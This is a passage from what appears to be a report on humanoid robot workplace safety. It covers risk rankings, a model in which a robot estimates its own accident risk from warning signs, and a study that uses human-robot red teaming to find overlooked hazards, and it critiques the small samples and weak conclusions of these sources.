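| Fall or toppling stop | 4 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 2= | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 | 2= |
| Sudden limb movement | 4 | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 2= | 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 | 5 |
| Person missed or seen late | 4 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 4= | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 1 |
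| Needless stops and bypassing | 4 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 4= | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 | 2= |
| Person or hand taken for an object | 3 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 6 | 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 | 6 |
| Dropped load | 3 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 7= | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 7 |
| Misread instruction or gesture | 3 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 7= | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | 8 |

The order of the risks differs between the cell and an open aisle because different people are near the robot and a different device stops it. In the cell, a gate switch stops the robot without having to detect a person, so a poor detector matters little. Most people who enter the cell do so because something has gone wrong, and they put their hands where the robot works. In an open aisle, most people are only passing, and the detector has to find every one of them.

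Without a fence, the risk class for restarts stays at 13, while the class for failing to detect a person rises from 11 to 14. Sudden limb movements drop in the ranking because they seem more likely during testing and repair than during routine work, a judgement based on a handful of videos.

Changing a single score would alter several of the rankings. If frequent stops in a busy aisle made falls "likely" instead of "possible", falls would tie for first place in the ranking without fences. A stable wheeled base could cut the probability score for falls to 1, which would put them last among the cases with a severity of 4. If a maker could show that its robot's arms cannot move fast enough to cause a lasting disability, sudden limb movements would rank below all the cases with a severity of 4.

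The severity of a fall is also open to dispute. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* considers protective footwear and the absence of children when assessing a falling robot of more than 30 kg. Safety shoes offer little protection if the robot hits a worker's head, so a severity score of 4 seems right for a full-size robot.

### Estimating risk from early signs

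Engineers normally assess a robot's risks before it starts work. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes that a humanoid also estimate its own risk from moment to moment, using small warning signs such as a slipping foot.

Wen collected 126 events from 48 research publications, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Wen and a second person coded the events and identified 241 warning signs. Balance and movement accounted for 29% of the signs, handling objects for 23%, and perception for 18%. In about 73% of the events, at least two signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

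The most common of the twelve accident types in Wen's sources was a fall onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%). Stop or restart accidents made up only 6 (4.8%). Half of the events come from videos, and people rarely film themselves clearing a jam, so these shares don't measure how often accidents happen or show that restarts are a minor danger.

The formula for the probability of an accident is

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

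Here m is the number of different warning signs and q is how often signs have occurred in a recent period. Wen sets a to 1.6, b to 2 and c to 1.2. The value of b determines how many different signs it takes before the estimate rises steeply. The robot's "trust", 1 − P, is its confidence in its own safety, not a worker's trust in it. When the robot's trust falls below 0.3, it takes emergency action.

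Wen applied the formula to a simulated fall. A foot slips, the torso jerks 0.48 seconds later, and at 1.12 seconds the centre of mass moves beyond the stability margin. The table shows what the formula gives for Wen's value of b and for values one higher and one lower. (Wen prints 0.46 for the middle step, a small rounding difference.)

| Time | Signs so far | P with b = 1 | P with b = 2 | P with b = 3 |
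|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | Foot slip | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.48 s | Torso jerk as well | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1.12 s | Centre of mass off to the side as well | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Emergency action starts when P exceeds 0.7. This happens at 0.48 seconds with b = 1, and at 1.12 seconds with b = 2, when the robot is already past its stability margin. With b = 3, it never happens. Changing b by one therefore determines whether the robot reacts in time for a worker standing beside it. Wen reports that this change preserves the model's general behaviour, but that is true only of the shape of the curve.

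The figure of 0.81 is not an observed accident rate either, because Wen counted a deviation as a warning sign only if a hazard followed. The data therefore exclude robots that slipped, jerked and recovered. If the same three signs appeared in 1,000 recoveries for every fall, the true probability of a fall after those signs would be about 0.1%.

Some of the emergency actions could be dangerous. The robot cancels its next step, which it may need to stay upright, and extends its arms, which could hit someone. These actions prevented the fall in the simulation, but Wen claims no experimental validation and describes the work as a conceptual foundation, not a system ready for use. Combining weak signs is still reasonable, because a robot that slowed down after a foot slip near a worker would have more time to respond to the next sign.

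### Red teaming with a robot

Red teaming means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), a team from the University of Michigan and NASA, used red teaming to find hazards missing from a robot's model of its work. They represented a job as a set of possible states and actions.

Each round has three steps. First, software lists what could happen if the robot took each action in each state. It then generates questions about the assumptions behind each action. For a warehouse robot, one assumption might be that the cell is empty before a restart. Finally, a chatbot generates broader questions, such as whether independent sources list other failures. In the experiments, ChatGPT suggested changes to the model, and one researcher narrowed them to between two and five at each step.

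Sheetz and colleagues tested the results on 400 planning tasks in eight settings, from house cleaning to a fictional nuclear attack. Each task began with randomly chosen failures, and the planner found a safe way to reach the goal in 350 of them (87.5%). The success rate ranged from 64% in the nuclear scenario to 100% for household assembly and repairs. In a separate Mars mission test, suggestions began to repeat by about the sixth round.

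Another 12 trials used physical robots. A NASA test robot for lunar habitats responded correctly in all seven of its trials, and Valkyrie, a legged humanoid, did so in three of five. In both failures, Valkyrie did not detect the hazard because changed lighting had affected its colour recognition. When the robots identified a hazard, they chose a suitable response, such as slowing down while a person walked through.

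Twelve trials are too few to estimate the method's reliability precisely. Even seven successes out of seven are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 65%. The failures do fit the earlier calculation for safety filters, in which better reasoning could not protect a worker the detector had missed.

The researchers took the failures in the planning tests from published sources, so the tests show only how well the method finds hazards that somebody has already described. Repeated suggestions may mean only that the team and the chatbot have run out of ideas. Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge that the method alone does not solve the problem of "unknown unknowns".

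### Whether rare combinations escape the list

One objection to a list of eight cases, or to Wen's twelve, is that serious accidents come from combinations nobody thought of. Wen's categories include 17 examples of warning signs, which can form 680 different groups of three, even ignoring order. If each group caused an accident once in ten million operating hours, an engineer could reasonably dismiss any one of them, but together they would cause about 61 accidents a year in a fleet that runs 900,000 hours annually.

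Much of this objection is right. Adding rows would not solve the problem, and the Bureau of Indian Standards itself warns that teams can rely too much on incomplete checklists.

Some safeguards can be chosen without a list of causes. The guide distinguishes between working forward from possible failures and working back from possible injuries. The 680 combinations lead to far fewer kinds of injury, because the robot can hit someone, fall on them, crush them or drop something on them. A fence keeps a passer-by out of reach whatever made the robot fall, and a weak gripper limits how badly it can injure a hand, whether the error began in the camera or in the planner. This is a strong reason to prefer distance, low speed and low force to software that tries to recognise each dangerous situation.

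The objection still holds where one event both causes the danger and disables the safeguard. Suppose workers complain about needless stops and a manager raises the detection threshold. Months later, a lamp fails above an aisle where someone is kneeling to pick up a dropped part. The robot, which had stopped for the obstruction, no longer detects anyone and restarts by itself. This scenario combines four of the eight cases (needless stops, a dropped load, a missed person and a restart). A team that scored each case separately would have assumed that the detector still worked as delivered.

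A team can look for such combinations without listing them all by asking, for each safeguard, which single event would both disable it and bring a person close to the robot. In this example, a restart button outside the aisle would interrupt the sequence of events, because somebody would have to look before pressing it. Combinations the team does not find this way may first appear as near misses, so it needs to record near misses and repeat the assessment when one does not fit any row.
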